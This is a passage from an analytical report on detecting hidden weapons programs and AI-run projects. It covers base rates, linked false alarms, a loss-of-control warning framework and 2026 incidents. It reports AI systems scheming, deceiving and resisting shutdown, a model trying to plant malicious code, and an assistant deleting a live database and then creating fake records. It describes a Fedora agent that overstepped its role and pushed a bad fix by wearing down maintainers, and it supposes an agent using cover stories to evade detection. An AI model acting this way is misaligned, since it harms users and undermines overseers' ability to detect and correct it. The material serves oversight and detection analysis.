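If investigators act only when three independent tests, each as good as the first, all flag the same project, they have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of catching the covert project. Each lawful project has a 0.01³, or one in a million, chance of being wrongly flagged by all three, so about one lawful project is still flagged.

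0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 1) ≈ 42%

About 42% of flags are now correct, but investigators miss a covert project 27% of the time. If they instead acted whenever any one of the three tests was positive, they would almost never miss one, but they would have to check nearly 30,000 lawful projects.

A good lead has much the same effect as extra tests. If a tip narrows the search to 1,000 projects, one of them covert, a project that a single test flags has about an 8% chance of being the covert one, and a project that two independent tests both flag has an 89% chance. This helps explain why so many of the methods in earlier sections worked better at checking a suspicion than at raising one.

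#### When the tests are not independent

Different tests often wrongly flag the same lawful project. A newly founded laboratory may look odd to its suppliers because it orders a strange mixture of goods, to its bank because it has no income, and to a hiring platform because nobody has heard of it. All three may be suspicious simply because the laboratory is new. Suppose the first test flags 10,000 lawful projects, one in ten of those also trips the second, and one in ten of those trips the third. Then 100 lawful projects remain, instead of the one that would remain if the tests erred independently.

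| Rule for acting | Lawful projects flagged | Chance of catching the covert one | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Any of three independent tests | 29,700 | 99.9% | 1 in 30,000 |
| All three, independent | 1 | 73% | 42% |
| All three, with linked false alarms | 100 | 73% | 1 in 138 |

If the three tests all relied on the same clue, they would be no better than one test. This was roughly the problem with Curveball's hundred reports, which were little better evidence than one. UNSCOM's case over the growth media was stronger because the sellers' invoices, the hospital statistics and the records of the ministry's own purchases came from different sources.

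Dependence also weakens the hope that some method or other will fire. Take five weaker methods, each with a 30% chance of noticing the covert project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Now suppose instead that the project has an even chance of a cover story so good that it defeats all five methods, and that otherwise each method has a 60% chance. Each still succeeds 30% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one fires falls to

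0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%

If the five always succeed or fail together, it is only 30%. An AI agent that tells every supplier, contractor and bank the same well-made story would push the figure toward 30%.

### Why known programs give no detection rate

The six main cases in this history can't show what share of concealed programs investigators find. The list leaves out any program that nobody found, so the detection rate calculated from it would be 100% whether six programs existed or 60.

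The list also distorts the comparison between methods. Defectors look effective partly because the Soviet case is famous, and a program whose staff all kept quiet would leave no such story. The known programs may also be unusually large, long-lived or careless. The known false alarms are also a selected group. An army had to occupy Iraq and search for the mobile laboratories before the world learned that they did not exist, whereas nobody has settled the argument over Al-Shifa.

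The same caution applies to the AI incidents of 2026. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went back through its records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether it is a coincidence that the incidents it reviewed all involved models from two companies. Other companies may have looked less hard or published less.

Ecologists partly solve this kind of problem by comparing what two search methods find. If one method finds ten cases, another finds eight, and four cases appear in both, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. But this requires independent methods and more cases than there are known weapons programs, and it cannot count programs that neither method could detect.

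Planting test cases is a better solution. The researchers who sent test orders to 38 DNA suppliers could measure the failure rate because they knew the suppliers should have stopped the orders. An authority could likewise have an AI agent place a suspicious but harmless set of orders and see who noticed. If it ran 20 such projects and suppliers reported six, the estimated detection rate would be 30%, with a plausible range of about 12% to 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but a list of past discoveries could not provide even a rough one. The result would apply only to projects resembling the planted ones.

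### AI on both sides

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that AI helps both those who hide weapons programs and those who look for them, but at different rates. AI can replace some of the scarce experts a program would otherwise have to recruit, and it can help investigators search satellite images, trade data and shipping records together. Commercial demand continuously improves the tools used by those hiding programs, whereas governments have tended to improve detection in jumps, after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991.

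Their model gives hiding tools a score of 20 and detection tools a score of 50 at the start, and tracks the gap between them:

gap = hiding score − detection score

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of catching a secret attempt is 98% when detection is ten points ahead and 12% when it is ten points behind. The table shows the chance that at least one secret nuclear attempt goes undetected over ten years, calculated from their results and assuming that more states try when detection is weak.

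| Hiding tools double every | With upgrades at the usual pace | With large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because the scores behind them are invented, as Allison and Herzog make clear. The formula is also sensitive: a fairly small change in the gap moves its result from near-certain detection to very little chance of detection. The more useful result is that better detection helps a great deal when hiding tools improve slowly and much less when they improve fast. In the fast case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into controlling the hiding tools and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

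The selection problem also affects their estimate of how often states try. They assume one secret attempt every 20 years, and support this partly by counting discoveries. Four efforts came to light between 1991 and 2024, and excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. If only half of all attempts come to light, the true rate is about 0.12 a year, and if only a tenth do, it is about 0.6.

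The nuclear case is also easier for seekers than the biological one, because a biological program, or the hypothetical laboratory, would start with a much smaller gap. Seekers outside government, however, don't have to wait for a crisis, since banks and software companies can buy the same AI models as everyone else. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to detect the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026.

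### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American military intelligence analysts organised partial evidence by listing things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or stockpiling equipment, and then watching for them. This method is called "indications and warning". An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

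Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI systems that escape their operators' control. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its operators did not intend
- manipulating people or other AI systems
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
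- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

The fifth comes closest to an AI-directed project, since it includes recruiting people and gaining access to outside tools and networks.

Six warning levels accompany the list. Level 0 is normal operation, and at Level 1 the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has failed and corrective measures don't work. The institute's *Q&A* says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and step in before the risk grows.

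Writing the indicators down beforehand helps protect against the mistakes of 2002, because an analyst who has already stated what would count as evidence finds it harder to treat a wall or an empty site as further proof. But the method still leaves much to judgment. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. It found three indicators together in the AI Security Institute's case, where Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code, although its scale lists two or more in the same system as a mark of Level 3. Level 2 is defensible because the incident happened during a test with safeguards switched off, but another analyst could use the same scale and choose a different level.

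An indication may also have more than one explanation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and then created more than 4,000 fake user records. They interpret the fake records as an attempt to hide the deletion, but these might also have been a second error by a system that fills gaps with invented data. They do not estimate how often each indicator appears in harmless systems, and nobody can do the base-rate calculation without that figure.

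They acknowledge other limits. Future systems may fail in ways not on the list, and events may move faster than people can respond. By Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use.

### The contributor to Fedora

A case from spring 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from clumsiness. Fedora is a version of the Linux operating system built by volunteers and employees of the software company Red Hat. On 27 May Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality testing, wrote to a contributor, Nathan Giovannini, to describe what he had found, copying the project's mailing lists. The original messages are in Fedora's list archive.

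An AI agent using Giovannini's account had assigned him dozens of bug reports that he had no power to resolve. It had closed others with comments that repeated the complaint or gave confident but questionable advice. It had also submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora, and answered each objection at such length that a maintainer gave in and accepted the fix. The first suspicious change was made on 7 April, seven weeks earlier, and regular activity had begun on 12 May.

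Giovannini replied that someone had stolen his login details and that the agent was not his. Williamson noticed that the GitHub account Giovannini now gave as his own was an hour old, and that his new emails did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson listed three possibilities: Giovannini was telling the truth, Giovannini had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled Giovannini's email and was writing the replies. Williamson said he did not know which was right, and nothing he had found so far looked "outright *malicious*".

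Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, pointed out that the early stage of a real attack could look the same. In the XZ attack, a contributor to a widely used compression program spent more than two years making helpful changes and gaining trust before planting a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer discovered the attack in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

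Most of the agent's conduct should barely change the result of the base-rate calculation, because a careless helper and a patient attacker would both have done it. The choice of targets might be slightly better evidence. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report by Joe Brockmeier for the Linux news site LWN.net, describes a second, probably connected account that had proposed changes to a tool for building software and to a component that gives programs extra privileges. An attacker would want to reach both of these, as well as the installer. But the agent had also meddled with dozens of bugs of no obvious value to an attacker, so analysts who pick out the three suspicious targets afterwards could be seeing a pattern that isn't there.

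The agent's main GitHub account has since been deleted, and its comments are harder to attribute because they now appear under "ghost", the name GitHub uses for every deleted user. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* states as fact that the account was stolen, but Williamson had left that question open, and Brockmeier called the motive a mystery.

Fedora could act before it solved the mystery. An administrator removed the account from its groups, Williamson warned other projects, and the Anaconda team reversed the faulty change, although two related ones had already gone out in a release. If Giovannini was innocent, he had lost some permissions that he could easily get back. Because these steps did little harm and could be undone, weak evidence was enough to justify them, whereas firing missiles at a factory requires much stronger evidence.

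### Who could join the clues

Clues about the hypothetical laboratory would be scattered among suppliers, contractors, a bank, a hiring platform and perhaps an AI provider, much as the early clues about Aum were split among a laser company, a customs post and a Tokyo police station. Some industries already have channels for sharing reports among their own companies. A 2001 American law lets banks share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing with one another. Software companies exchange warnings about hackers through industry centres. In 2025, several leading AI companies agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum.

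Companies in different industries have few channels for sharing suspicions. The FBI has staff in its field offices who take calls from companies about possible weapons of mass destruction, and a chemical supplier, a bank and an AI provider could all call the same person. But that person hears only what someone already found worrying enough to report. Nobody has the job of collecting slightly odd events, such as a refused order or a client who never appears, which are meaningful only in combination.

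The law is part of the reason. A bank generally may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so it cannot simply ask a supplier to exchange information. American law stops email and messaging companies from volunteering the contents of customers' messages, with exceptions such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. European data protection law requires a specific lawful purpose for each use of personal data. Competitors who discuss their customers may also break competition law.

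An organization that combined clues would need two safeguards that the agencies lacked in 2002. It would have to record the original source of each clue, so that a supplier's worry passed on to a bank and then to a platform was not counted as three separate warnings. It would also need a way to withdraw a bad report from everyone who had received it, which the DIA failed to do with the exile group's informant.

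#### The case against wide monitoring

The same arithmetic leads to a civil-liberties objection. If one project in a million is covert, nearly everyone the system flags is innocent, and they may never learn why an order was late or an account was closed. Researchers might avoid lawful but unusual work so as not to attract attention. A government with a system for finding hidden laboratories would also be tempted to use it on tax evaders, migrants or political opponents, who are far more numerous and easier to find.

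Supporters of monitoring can reply that companies already hold these records, so the question is who may combine them and when. Cryptographic methods let two companies learn whether they share a customer without revealing their other customers. This reduces the exposure of bystanders, but it finds a match only if the agent used the same name, address or account with both companies.

Investigators can also examine records in stages. With the three independent tests from the earlier calculation, suppliers would check their own orders for all one million projects. Investigators would then request bank records only for the 10,001 or so projects that the suppliers flagged, and AI providers' logs only for the 101 or so that were still suspicious after that. The final result would be the same as running every test on every project, but investigators would read far fewer private records.

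Critics could fairly object that this still starts with a check on everybody, and that rules written for a rare danger tend to loosen once the system exists. Requiring a court order at the second stage, publishing counts of false alarms and putting an expiry date in the law would partly address this. Even if everything worked as designed, investigators would read the AI logs of about 100 innocent customers to find at most one guilty one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the covert project could do, which these calculations cannot determine.
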